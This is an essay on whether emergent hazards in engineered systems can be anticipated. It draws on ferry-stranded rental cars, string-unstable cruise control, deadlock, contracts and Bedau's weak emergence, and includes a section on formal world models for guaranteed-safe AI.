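# Are Emergent Hazards Relative to a Model or Impossible to Anticipate?

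## Hazards, models and what it means to anticipate one

An emergent hazard is a dangerous condition that arises when parts operate together, even though each part works as specified. Engineers have met such hazards in aircraft, telephone networks, power grids and road traffic, but researchers disagree about whether they can always be anticipated. One view, common among those who verify systems by mathematical proof, is that the builders reasoned from an incomplete description and could have found the danger with a fuller one. Some systems theorists answer that no finite description covers the surroundings in which real systems operate, so some dangers will be discovered only when they cause harm.

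Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, describe a case from the coast of Washington State, where people depend on car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The devices and the ferries both worked as designed, but the ferries carried the cars with their engines off, so the devices disabled them. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferries stood idle until enough tow trucks arrived.

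### Losses, hazards and models

A loss is an outcome that people want to prevent, such as a death or a destroyed vehicle. A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that leads to a loss when the environment, meaning everything outside the system, is unfavourable. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, the release of radioactive material is the hazard, the deaths are the loss, and the wind and the nearby city are part of the environment. Engineers can influence the release but not the wind, so Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around the parts that its designers can at least partly control. Those parts are the system's components. An analyst has to choose the boundary, and another analyst may choose a different one.

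Engineers work out what a system will do by deriving consequences from a model, which is a finite description of the system's parts, their possible behaviours, their interactions and their environment. A model can be a set of equations, a computer simulation or a diagram with rules. Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, separates two choices that go into any model, its scope and its resolution. Scope is the set of components and the span of time that the model includes. Resolution is how finely it distinguishes one state from another. On a map, scope would be the area covered and resolution the smallest feature that can be printed.

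Ryan considers scope more important than resolution. He argues that if two descriptions have the same scope and differ only in resolution, any property visible in the coarse one is also present in the fine one, however hard it is to spot. A description with too narrow a scope may lack the property altogether. The rental car example supports his argument, since a model of one parked car does not include the ferry, even if it records the car's motion to the millimetre. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) objects that scope and resolution are not the only factors, because what observers already know about a system's inner workings also affects what they class as emergent.

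Large systems are hard to analyse in one piece, so engineers often give each component an assume-guarantee contract, which states what the component guarantees as long as its surroundings meet a stated assumption. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) works through an automated emergency-braking system in which a supervisor sends speed commands to a vehicle. The vehicle's contract includes the assumption that every command lies between 0 and 6 metres per second, with tighter limits when the car is to slow down or stop. It guarantees that the actual speed will be within half a metre per second of the command one time step later. If a command of 8 metres per second arrives, the contract places no requirement on the vehicle.

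Assumptions are easy to get slightly wrong. The supervisor in this example receives two kinds of traffic warning, one urgent and one less so, and it has to let the car move again and again. The assumption in the case study that Narter and colleagues adapted was that each warning would keep switching off. But the two warnings could then alternate for ever, and the car would never move. Narter and colleagues therefore assume recurring moments when neither warning is on.

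A proof of safety depends on all these choices. *Pacti* (2023), which describes a software platform for calculating with contracts, formally defines a component as the set of behaviours it can show. The component satisfies a property if all those behaviours meet it. The proof therefore covers the behaviours somebody put into the model, in environments that meet the contract's assumption, and for the property somebody wrote down.

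### A line of cars

Suppose a lead car and twenty followers drive in a single lane. Each follower has adaptive cruise control (ACC), which measures the gap to the car ahead and speeds up or brakes accordingly. Each controller has what *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) calls local stability, meaning that any error in the follower's spacing dies away when the car ahead keeps a constant speed. But when the car ahead varies its speed, the follower overreacts, and at the worst frequency its speed variation is 10 per cent larger than that of the car ahead.

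Suppose the leader's speed rises and falls by 1 m/s around a steady cruising speed. The first follower's speed then varies by 1.1 m/s and the second's by 1.21 m/s. The variation at follower number *n* is $1.1^n$ m/s, which is 5.05 m/s at the seventeenth and 6.7 m/s at the twentieth.

One of the standard controllers that Korbmacher and colleagues analyse will behave in exactly this way. It compares the car's speed with the speed that would suit the present gap, and removes the difference at a rate set by a response time $\tau$. The suitable speed is the gap divided by a desired time gap $T$. This controller is locally stable for all positive values of $T$ and $\tau$. For string stability, which means that disturbances do not grow as they pass along a line of cars, $T$ has to be at least twice $\tau$. With $T = 1.4$ seconds and $\tau = 1.2$ seconds the controller is locally stable and string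 unstable. From the equations of motion, the follower's variation divided by that of the car ahead is

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{(a-\omega^2)^2+\omega^2/\tau^2}}, \qquad a=\frac{1}{T\tau},$$

where $\omega$ is the frequency of the variation in radians per second. The ratio peaks at 1.10, for a variation that repeats every 12.6 seconds or so. A variation that repeats every five seconds shrinks to about 41 per cent at each car, and one that repeats once a minute grows by less than 1 per cent per car.

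At a cruising speed of 22 m/s, these cars keep an average gap of 31 metres. At the worst frequency, the gap in front of the twentieth follower grows and shrinks by about 11 metres. The hazard is a gap too short for the car behind to brake in time. Whether a collision follows depends on the environment, such as a wet patch of road or a driver who cuts in.

No controller in the line is faulty. A model of one follower behind a steady leader does not show the growth, because there are no changes in the leader's speed for the follower to amplify. If the leader's speed varies, the model shows the follower amplifying the variation by a factor of 1.1, but an extra tenth of a metre per second looks harmless. The large swings appear only in a model of the whole line. No description of a single car includes them, yet anyone who knows the factor and how the cars are arranged can derive them with a pocket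 calculator. Much of the argument about emergence depends on which of those two facts a writer considers decisive.

Real cars behave like this. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven car models of the 2018 model year, from two manufacturers, over more than 1,200 miles. They fitted an equation to how each car responded to a lead vehicle, and found every model string unstable at both its shortest and its longest following setting. They then put seven identical cars in a line behind a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour. Each car braked harder than the one in front of it. The last fell below 25 miles per hour, and its controller switched off and left the driver in charge. The drop in speed had grown from 6 miles per hour to 25, an average increase of roughly 23 per cent per car.

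When Gunter and colleagues simulated the same line of cars using the equation they had fitted to pairs, the last car slowed only to about 33 miles per hour, which was not slow enough to switch off its controller. The model built from pairs therefore implied that the disturbance would grow, but understated how much. They also caution that human drivers may amplify disturbances even more.

A line of such cars can become unstable even if the leader does not brake. Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) found that slight disturbances from the changing slope of the road were enough. How quickly a disturbance grows depends heavily on how much each car amplifies it. *NOVA* (2026), a search for interpretable car-following formulas, gives 0.65 per cent per car for waves that last 90 seconds, or only 14 per cent over twenty cars.

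### Three meanings of "unforeseeable"

After an accident, someone usually calls the hazard unforeseeable. They may mean that nobody foresaw it, that the model in use did not imply it, or that no model anyone could have built beforehand would have implied it. Each claim requires different evidence.

A hazard is unanticipated if nobody foresaw it, and we can check this in meeting notes, hazard logs and people's memories. A hazard can be unanticipated even though the model implied it, as when an engineer has the factor of 1.1 on file but never multiplies it along the line. The claim must also specify who failed to foresee the hazard. Axelsson (2022) points out in *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence* that surprise depends on what a person already knows, and that once somebody has described a phenomenon, people who have never met it can anticipate it. For commercial cruise controllers,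 even the weakest claim, that nobody foresaw the hazard, is doubtful. Researchers had already shown in the mid-1990s that one design, which keeps a constant distance to the car ahead, should be ruled out on grounds of stability. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability of present systems to manufacturers' preference for comfort and smooth driving, which sounds more like a trade-off than an oversight.

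Whether a model implies a hazard is a question of logic and does not depend on what anyone believes or expects. A hazard that does not follow from a model is emergent relative to that model, though another model may well imply it. For example, the growth of the swings is emergent relative to the model with a steady leader, even though an experienced traffic engineer might have expected it on a hunch.

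The claim that no possible model would have anticipated the hazard is far stronger. A hazard is impossible to anticipate if nobody could have derived it from any model built from the knowledge available before it first occurred. A single counterexample refutes this claim, and the formula above is a counterexample for the cars. Establishing the claim requires an argument that covers every model people could have built, so a record of what they failed to think of is not enough.

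Two restrictions keep this last claim from being trivially false. The model must draw only on knowledge from before the event, since anyone can add the missing rule afterwards. It must also imply the hazard in enough detail for someone to act on it. "Something may go wrong on a ferry" was true before the rental cars seized up, but it would not have led the company to change its device. The amount of detail required is a matter of judgement, and two people can disagree about whether a hazard was anticipatable simply because they describe it in different amounts of detail.

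The differences matter to an official who must decide whether these cars may use the motorway. She has a correct proof that every follower settles down behind a steady leader. If the growth already follows from the model and nobody has worked it out, she should ask for more calculation. If the model is too narrow, she should ask for one with a varying leader and a full line of cars. The growth appears in that model, and a desired time gap of 2.4 seconds instead of 1.4 would stop it. A proof about the wider model may then be enough for this hazard. If the hazard were impossible to anticipate, no proof obtained beforehand would help, and she would have to rely on measures that work even when nobody has identified the danger, such as spare distance between cars, monitoring, or a small trial fleet.

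### Who holds what

Rushby, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, holds in *On Emergent Misbehavior* that emergence is relative to our models, so what looks emergent today becomes an ordinary consequence once someone explains it. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls behaviour weakly emergent if the parts and their rules determine it completely but we can derive it from them only by simulation. Believers in strong emergence hold that a whole can have properties that nobody could deduce even from complete knowledge of its parts and their arrangement. Defenders of the open-world view attribute the difficulty of anticipating hazards to the environment, because nobody can list all its relevant objects, events and interactions in advance.

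Systems theorists disagree about whether emergent hazards can be anticipated, so the dispute is not simply between verification and systems theory. Leveson and Thomas base their method on systems theory and insist that safety is an emergent property, but they also claim that analysts can find "unknown unknowns" early in development. Axelsson reports the opposite opinion from two other systems engineers, Boardman and Sauser, who hold that emergence in large combinations of systems "cannot be completely foreseen".

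Ryan goes further and argues that no mathematical model or simulation can reproduce the first appearance of a new emergent property. Ryan's reason is that a theory predicting such a property has to extrapolate nonlinearly from properties already observed. Many extrapolations are possible, and only an experiment can show which is correct. Even if Ryan is right, theorists could still list candidate properties without being certain which will appear. Such a list may be enough for safety, because engineers can guard against a hazard without being sure it will occur.

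Rushby doesn't fit neatly on the verifier's side either. He traces emergent misbehaviour to ignorance of the requirements, of what each component can do, or of how the components interact, and he recommends systematic ways to reduce it. But he also says that widespread emergent misbehaviour "seems inevitable", and he calls his diagnosis very similar to that of Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents*.

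## The case that emergence is relative to a model

Rushby can consistently expect emergent misbehaviour to be widespread and attribute all of it to ignorance, because he is predicting that people will keep leaving things out of their models. The claim that emergence is relative to a model is a logical one, and calling a hazard emergent means little until you name the model. The strongest form of the view adds the practical claim that some finite description of the parts and their surroundings implies the hazard, and that engineers can find that description, or a good enough one, before anyone gets hurt. The logical claim has been stated precisely since 1948, but the practical claim is harder to establish.

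### Parts, attributes and a theory

The philosophers of science Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, wrote against the idea, which C. D. Broad and others had defended, that some properties of a whole are unpredictable in an absolute sense. They argued that the question "is this property emergent?" has no answer until the person asking it has said what counts as a part, which attributes of the parts may be used, and which theory is available. Their definition has a place for each. A characteristic $W$ of an object is emergent relative to a theory $T$, a part relation $Pt$ and a class of attributes $G$ if $W$ cannot be deduced, by means of $T$, from a complete description of the object's $Pt$-parts in terms of $G$. If $D$ stands for that description, $W$ is emergent when

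$$T \cup D \nvdash W .$$

In Hempel and Oppenheim's examples, the volume of a brick wall follows from the volumes of its bricks but not from the volumes of its molecules. The voltage of several batteries does not follow from their separate voltages unless the description includes how they are connected. A strip of copper and a strip of zinc in sulphuric acid will drive a current along a wire, but nobody can deduce this from a theory that has no laws about batteries. The attributes of the parts used in the deduction also need a limit. If "forms a transparent liquid when combined with oxygen" counts as an attribute of hydrogen, then the transparency of water follows trivially, and any other property could be made to follow in the same way.

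The line of cars shows how much these choices matter. When the leader's speed varies by 1 m/s at the worst frequency, the twentieth follower's speed varies by 6.7 m/s. If the parts are cars, the attributes are each car's amplification factor and place in the line, and the theory includes the rule that the factors multiply from one car to the next, then the 6.7 m/s can be deduced.

If the description leaves out the cars' places, the large swings no longer follow from it, so they are emergent. Twenty cars with a factor of 1.1 might be driving in twenty separate lanes, each behind its own leader, and then no follower would vary by more than 1.1 m/s. The swings are also emergent if the description includes the places but divides the line into radar units, brake valves and chips instead of cars, because a brake valve has no amplification factor for the speed of the car ahead. Finally, if the description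 keeps whole cars and their places but the theory lacks the multiplication rule, someone might suppose that the excesses add up, a tenth of a metre per second for each car, and expect 3 m/s at the twentieth follower.

Hempel and Oppenheim point out that we can derive the weight of a water molecule from the weights of its atoms only if we already know that weights add. That is an empirical finding, and relativity has shown it to be slightly wrong. The multiplication rule for cars is also only approximate. The equations that Gunter and colleagues fitted to pairs of cars implied that the disturbance would grow, but not that the last controller would switch off. The shutdown was therefore emergent relative to that model and the growth was not, although both happened to the same cars in the same test.

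Some of Hempel and Oppenheim's opponents fell back on the claim that certain phenomena could not have been predicted before they were first observed, because the laws needed to predict them could not have been reached from the information then available. This is nearly the claim that a hazard is impossible to anticipate. Hempel and Oppenheim reply that in 1871 Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict a new one, germanium, and correctly stated several of its properties and those of some of its compounds. Chemists discovered the element in 1886. Hempel and Oppenheim also cite a more recent example, the atomic bomb, whose explosion physicists had predicted from established principles.

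Mendeleev's prediction of germanium disproves the general claim that nobody can predict what nobody has seen. But he had a pattern with a gap in it, and a new kind of hazard may not correspond to a gap in any pattern that engineers know, so his success does not establish whether a particular hazard was predictable.

Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that emergence is "not an ontological trait inherent in some phenomena" but a sign of how much we know at a given time. Under their definition, whatever follows from the theory and the parts is non-emergent, even if the only way to find it is to run the rules step by step, the case Bedau calls weak emergence. The definition also leaves the choice of theory open. Hempel and Oppenheim mention a stricter proposal by the philosopher Paul Henle, that a phenomenon is emergent if nobody could have predicted it from the theories accepted and the data available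 before it occurred. The difference between "a theory" and "the theories accepted at the time" matters a great deal after an accident.

### What a closer look cannot find

Hempel and Oppenheim treat all omissions much alike. Ryan distinguishes omissions of resolution from omissions of scope, and in doing so partly concedes the other side's case.

Ryan argues that a coarse description contains nothing that a fine one of the same scope lacks, because some rule converts the fine one into the coarse one, as averaging pixels turns a sharp photograph into a blurred one. People who miss a property in the fine description have not found the right rule. He therefore classes such a property as a limitation of the observer, even if no computer could carry out the conversion.

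When a description is too narrow, however, no rule can recover what lies outside it. One of Ryan's examples is a method for splitting a secret number into pieces so that any $k$ pieces reveal it, while $k-1$ pieces leave every value equally likely. A small version with $k=2$ uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Suppose the secret is 7. The pieces are points on the line $7+3x$, whose slope of 3 was chosen at random, and the line gives 10 at $x=1$ and 2 at $x=2$. Someone who holds only the first piece learns nothing about the secret, however closely she examines that piece, because each of the eleven possible secrets fits it with exactly one slope. With both pieces she can work out the slope, $2-10=-8$, which is 3 modulo 11, and then the secret, $10-3=7$.

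Ryan calls such a property a novel emergent property and considers it at least partly ontological, meaning that it belongs to the system and not just to the observer. If he is right, Hempel and Oppenheim's denial was too sweeping, since the secret is absent from each piece and the large swings are absent from each car. But a person with both pieces can derive the secret, which shows that a property absent from every part can still be derived from the parts together. Ryan's point is therefore compatible with the relative view, and it gives engineers a reason to widen a model before they refine it.

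Ryan applies the same idea to what people call emergent behaviour. A description of a key alone doesn't include its ability to open a certain door, because that is a property of the key and the lock together. Similarly, stranding a shipload of passengers was a property of the anti-theft device and the ferry together. A model that included the ferry would have exposed the hazard, but the modeller would have needed a reason to think of ferries.

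Ryan tries to concede more in his later sections. He argues that naissance emergence, his name for the first appearance of a new property, can't be predicted because several extrapolations fit the same observations. This standard is too strict. Any finite set of observations fits many laws, so nobody could predict even tomorrow's sunrise with certainty. Mendeleev described germanium before it was discovered, and he didn't have that certainty either.

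Ryan's remarks on the practical limits of the framework are more troubling for the relative view. The framework needs a finite list of possible states. Ryan thinks physics provides one for material systems, because Planck's constant limits how finely their states can differ. He sees no comparable limit for minds or social systems, and observes that we apparently cannot list in advance every thought a person might have. When a hazard depends on what a driver or an air traffic controller decides, the list of possibilities in the model is an approximation that somebody chose. An engineer can be cautious and let the modelled driver do anything the car is physically capable of. But such a driver can cause a crash in almost any model, so the engineer has to rule out some actions, and she may rule out one that a real driver would take.

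### How a verified system can fail

Rushby, an engineer, holds that emergence is relative to a model. He notes that traffic jams look emergent in a model where drivers keep to their own speeds. Jams follow once the model includes the rule that in heavy traffic a fast car cannot overtake a slow one and has to brake. He warns that such a repair may require a substantial change to the theory of the parts.

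Rushby then asks how a system can fail after engineers have verified both its components and its design. One answer is that they proved properties P, Q and R, but the system lacked some property S that nobody had written down. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, a later version of the talk, Rushby (2013) calls S a *needed* property that people did not think about. People may miss S because the language used to describe the components has no word for it, just as the specification of a single cruise controller has no term for the twentieth gap in a line. Rushby says the engineers would have found the failure if they had tried to verify S.

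The other possibility is an interaction that nobody included. Engineers verify that components A and B together deliver P, and that A and C together deliver Q. But C can affect what goes on between A and B, so the three together do not deliver P:

$$A\parallel B \vdash P, \qquad A\parallel C \vdash Q, \qquad A\parallel B\parallel C \nvdash P .$$

The ferry fits this pattern. Let A be the rental car with its anti-theft device, B the customer with the key, and C the ferry. Let P be the property that the customer can drive away when she likes, and Q the property that the car reaches the far shore. The car and the customer together satisfy P, and the car and the ferry together satisfy Q. When all three are combined, P fails, although each is doing what it should.

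This is odd if we define a component as the set of behaviours it can show. On that definition, composing components means keeping only the behaviours that all of them permit. Adding the ferry can remove behaviours but cannot create new ones, so if every behaviour of the car and the customer satisfied P, the proof should still have held. It failed because the model of the car and its customer never included a car that moves while its engine is off, so the engineers had proved P only for a simpler car than the one they built. Rushby also calls such failures "overlooked assumptions", which is probably the better name. He gives these failures as the reason the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

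### Deadlock, from surprise to routine check

Deadlock is a strong example for the relative view. When computers began to run several programs at once, the whole machine would occasionally stop for good, although each program ran perfectly by itself. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues report in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)* that nobody could explain these halts at first, and that a full explanation came around 1970.

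Their example is a seat reservation system. Some of its processes lock the payment records and then the seat plan, and others lock them in the reverse order. Only one process can hold a lock at a time, and any other process that needs it has to wait. If all the processes use the same order, they can run forever. But suppose a payment-first process has locked the payment records and a seat-first process has locked the seat plan. Each keeps its lock while it waits for the other's, so both wait forever.

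If one process of each kind starts at about the same time, their four requests can come in six orders. Four of the six end in deadlock, because each process makes its first request before either makes its second. A programmer can list the six orders by hand in a minute. On a real machine, a process usually gets both its locks in quick succession, which is presumably why the halts were only occasional and so hard to explain. Today programmers avoid the problem by making every process take its locks in the same order. Model checkers, which are programs that explore every reachable state of a design, routinely check for deadlock.

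Kopetz and colleagues describe deadlock as unpredictable even in theory. If two processes request a lock at the same instant, the circuit enters an unstable state, and nobody can predict which process will get it. A particular deadlock may therefore be unpredictable, but someone who wants to protect the system only has to know that deadlock is possible.

They also still call deadlock emergent now that everyone understands it. By their definition, a phenomenon is emergent if it differs in kind from anything the isolated parts do, and no process running alone waits forever. For Hempel and Oppenheim, deadlock stopped being emergent once a theory implied it. Both sides agree on what happens inside the machine and how to prevent it, so this part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "emergent".

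### Checking the contracts

A similarly routine check, on assume-guarantee contracts, exposes the growing swings in the line of cars. In the classical method, which Rushby outlines in *Composing Safe Systems*, engineers verify each component against its own contract. They then have to show that the components around it guarantee what it assumes.

Suppose every follower has the same contract, which assumes that the speed of the car ahead varies by at most 1 m/s and guarantees that the follower's own speed varies by at most 1.1 m/s. If the leader's speed varies by 1 m/s, the first follower's assumption holds, and its speed varies by at most 1.1 m/s. The second follower also assumes a variation of at most 1 m/s, but the first follower's guarantee allows 1.1 m/s, so the check fails at the second follower. The engineer can see that something is wrong without knowing about traffic waves or testing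 twenty cars in a row.

Even a cruder contract would have revealed the problem. Suppose the contract assumes, as local stability does, that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. When the first follower corrects an error in its own spacing, its speed changes, so the second follower's assumption is false even though the leader's speed has stayed constant.

A safe system can fail the check. This contract does not account for frequency, so a line of cars would fail even if it met only variations that repeat every five seconds, which die out along the line. More informative contracts help. If each follower guarantees at most 1.1 times the variation ahead, the engineer can calculate that the leader's speed may vary by no more than about 0.16 m/s if the twentieth follower is to stay within 1.1 m/s. Alternatively, she can lengthen the desired time gap from 1.4 to 2.4 seconds. Each car then passes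 on a regular variation no larger than the one it receives, and the contracts fit together for a line of any length.

The check compares only what people have written in the contracts. If two cars' radars interfered with each other and no contract mentioned radio signals, the contracts could all be compatible and the hazard would remain.

Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, make room for such omissions in the mathematics. In Rushby's account, they start from the observation that a goal such as avoiding collisions means nothing to a brake or a steering unit. They therefore look for local goals $g_1,\dots,g_n$, one for each component, which together are equivalent to the safety goal of the whole system. Since the list may be incomplete, they add an unknown term $X$ and try to make it as small as possible:

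$$\text{system is safe} \iff g_1 \land g_2 \land \dots \land g_n \land X .$$

Suppose each follower's local goal is to amplify variation by a factor of no more than 1.1, and the system's goal is to keep every follower's variation within 1.1 m/s. The limit of 0.16 m/s on the leader's variation would then serve as $X$, though cars that amplify less could tolerate more variation from the leader.

Filling in $X$ was harder on a real vehicle. Black and Koopman derived goals for the main subsystems of a semi-autonomous vehicle and monitored both the system and subsystem goals while it ran. The subsystem monitors caught some violations of the system's safety goal and missed others, so the local goals did not fully cover the system's goal. Rushby thinks the approach rests on an "impoverished view" of how local goals compose when components interact. The line of cars partly supports his view, since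 the trouble there comes from how the factors multiply, which is awkward to express as one more item at the end of a list.

Some properties do not carry over from the parts to the whole even when every part has them in full. The standard example is noninterference, a computer security requirement that whatever a secret user does, the public could have observed the same things. Daryl McCullough constructed a counterexample in the 1980s that goes roughly as follows. Machines A and B exchange secret messages, and A also receives secret messages from an outside source. At a public signal, each machine announces whether the number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Each may also send the other a dummy message at any time. An announcement from A alone reveals nothing about the outside source, because a dummy message might have made the count odd or even. B's announcement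 alone reveals nothing either. But once the machines are connected, every message between them enters both counts. If one machine announces "odd" and the other "even", the public can deduce that the outside source sent an odd number of messages, which was meant to be secret.

A requirement that applies to each behaviour separately still holds when composition removes some behaviours. Noninterference can fail because it depends on which other behaviours were possible, and connecting the machines removed the ones that had kept the secret information hidden. This is consistent with the relative view, since a model of both machines implies the leak. But it shows that a certificate for each part may leave out too much to reason from, and that somebody may have to analyse the whole system.

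### World models for AI systems

Some researchers who want to prove that AI systems are safe openly accept the relative view. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that anyone can audit. The proof shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Under the proposal, the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them, meaning that it allows for more than can really happen. For the cars, that might mean calculating with a factor of 1.2 when tests have given 1.1. Over-approximation protects against errors in the numbers, but not against an effect that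 the model leaves out.

Dalrymple went on to direct a programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, at the British research agency ARIA. The programme originally planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI that would work with its mathematical tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says he cancelled that part because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he needed would soon exist anyway. He decided instead to extend the tools beyond controlling physical systems to software, hardware and groups of interacting agents. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

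By May 2026 the programme had a new director. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that it had moved £18 million from machine learning to the tools and would start with cybersecurity. She cites the urgency of the threat and an earlier American programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. Software also suits the relative view unusually well, because a program's text describes what the program will do far more completely than any set of equations describes a motorway.

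Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people's trust will depend on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans will have to examine carefully. One part of the programme is meant to help them find hidden assumptions. Another would check, while a system runs, whether observations still agree with the model of its environment.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) proposes writing the world model as a readable program, so that people can check its coherence directly instead of inferring it from a trained network's predictions. The paper also treats the model and the true environment as separate objects, and a coherent program can still describe the wrong environment. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine their models as they act, and detect and correct departures from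 what their designers intended. But an agent that learns about a hazard by encountering it has not anticipated it. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that even accurate predictions are not enough to establish safety, since errors can also enter through the observations, the planning or later updates.

A formal model can be valid without being faithful to what it describes. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to turn written descriptions of nine simple games into formal models. Each language model made three attempts at each game, 135 in all. All but one of the results passed checks for mechanical soundness, such as whether probabilities summed to one and whether actions led to states that existed. The researchers then compared the states, actions and transitions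 with a reference model written by hand, following each game for up to three moves. Only 28 of the 134 sound models matched exactly. The average agreement score was 0.37 out of 1, and the most common fault was structure that the reference did not contain.

Some of these mismatches may be harmless. For example, the score falls if a language model splits one state into two, but this is a difference in resolution and need not change what follows. Still, the mismatches occurred even in small games with known rules. A verifier that works from one of the other 106 models could produce a valid proof about a different game from the one being played.

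### Rules written after the accident

A critic can accept the logic and still doubt that it is useful, because after an accident someone can always add a rule from which the accident follows. The people who wrote Rushby's rule about overtaking, for example, presumably already knew about traffic jams. Kopetz and colleagues concede that scientists often formulate the laws of emergent phenomena only after the event, because it would take "a very knowledgeable mind" to predict everything that many interacting parts might do. If a richer model is always available in hindsight, the relative view fits any accident record, and engineers learn nothing from it about the next accident.

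Hempel and Oppenheim hold that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction, had people taken account of it in time. A rule invented after an accident passes this test too easily, because engineers who had known the rule would have predicted the accident. Henle's stricter proposal excludes such rules, since it admits only the theories and data that people had beforehand.

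Several of the missing rules pass even Henle's test. Deadlock required no new law of nature, and anyone could have read the two processes' instructions and listed the six orders. Every driver knew that you cannot overtake in heavy traffic. The factor of 1.1 follows from equations of motion that an engineer would write down anyway to design the controller. In these cases people knew the rule that the model left out, so they could have anticipated the hazards, whether or not they did. The critic's point holds only where people lacked the knowledge itself, and finding out how often that happens requires looking at actual accidents.

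Defenders of the relative view also reply that a rule protects every system built after it, even if it comes too late for the first victims. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Better steel and regular inspection probably account for some of that improvement, but deadlock also became less common as the theory improved, and a change of materials can't explain that decline.

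The strength of this reply depends on whether people apply the rule once it is known, and whether there is a later system to protect. Two decades after researchers had ruled out one cruise-control design as unstable, carmakers were still selling string-unstable cars. Dalrymple and colleagues take seriously the possibility that advanced AI could threaten the survival of humanity, and a rule learnt from an accident that killed everyone would help nobody. That is a good reason for them to insist on having the world model first.

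Finally, engineers have to learn faster than their systems produce new interactions. Rushby quotes an estimate that the amount of safety-critical code in aircraft and spacecraft doubles every two years. A system of twenty components contains 1,140 groups of three that could produce a failure like the ferry's, and a system of forty contains 9,880. Nearly all of these groups will be harmless, and a single good rule can prevent failures in many of them at once, as the fixed order for taking locks did, but nobody has shown that most hazards have such a rule.

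## Weak emergence and behaviour that can only be found by simulation

Some hazards may have no short rule that predicts them. Engineers could have a complete and correct model from which the hazard follows, yet might find it only by running the model step by step. Bedau (1997) named this situation "weak emergence" in the paper of that title. It differs from cases in which the model left something out, and from strong emergence, with which the philosopher David Chalmers contrasts it.

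### The definition and the glider

Bedau considers a system of small parts whose states change according to a fixed rule. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, "but only by simulation". The external conditions are the starting state and, in an open system, whatever later enters from outside. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2003) restates the definition so that one derives the property from all the facts about the small parts, again only by simulation.

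To simulate a system is to apply its rule over and over. If $D$ is the rule and $s_0$ the starting state, the state after $t$ steps is

$$s_t = \underbrace{D(D(\cdots D}_{t\ \text{times}}(s_0)\cdots)).$$

The large swings in the line of cars are not weakly emergent, because they can be calculated directly from a power of 1.1, without working through the followers one at a time. Without such a formula, the work needed to predict behaviour grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one wants to look.

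Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead, and all the cells change together. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise it dies. The best-known pattern is the glider, shown here with live cells as #:

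```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

In Conway's Game of Life, a glider reappears one cell down and one to the right after four steps. The rule covers only the births and deaths of cells, yet the pattern travels. Working through those four steps is enough to predict that a glider alone on the grid will have moved a million cells diagonally after four million steps, without simulating the rest.

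It is usually much harder to predict whether a jumble of live cells will produce a glider. Bedau asks whether a glider appears within 100 steps and survives for at least twelve. If every cell starts dead, or every cell starts alive, the answer is obvious. For a random scatter, he knows no method except running it. He shows two examples, one with a glider by step 26 and one with none by step 115. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino is just as hard to predict. It throws out debris and gliders for 1,103 steps before the debris settles into a stable arrangement that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

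Bedau holds that the need to simulate is a fact about the system. It depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, regardless of whether anyone has looked for one. A being with unlimited calculating speed would get through the R pentomino's 1,103 steps faster than we do, but would still have to go through them. Ryan, by contrast, would count the difficulty as a limitation of the observer.

Simulation can still lead to general knowledge. One can run many random scatters, measure how often gliders appear, and state the result as a law of probability. Bedau also describes a model by Norman Packard in which simple agents evolve while they search for food. When mutation rates could also evolve, they tended to fall to between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. In one run the researchers scrambled every agent's genes at step 333,333, and the average mutation rate rose sharply and later fell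 back.

An engineer can look for hazards in the same way, but her runs cover only the starting conditions she tries. If a hazard does not appear in 1,000 independent random runs, she can be 95 per cent confident only that it occurs in fewer than about three runs in a thousand, a limit far too high for an aircraft.

### Ignorance, shortcuts and noise

Rushby takes the same view of weak emergence, calling it "just a reflection of ignorance". If someone later finds a way to predict the behaviour without simulation, then it was never weakly emergent.

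Bedau partly concedes this. He has no proof that the R pentomino's fate lacks a shorter derivation, and adds that "for all I know there is no such proof". His evidence is that nobody has found a shortcut, but we would expect the same if one existed and people didn't know about it. So Rushby may be right about any particular pattern.

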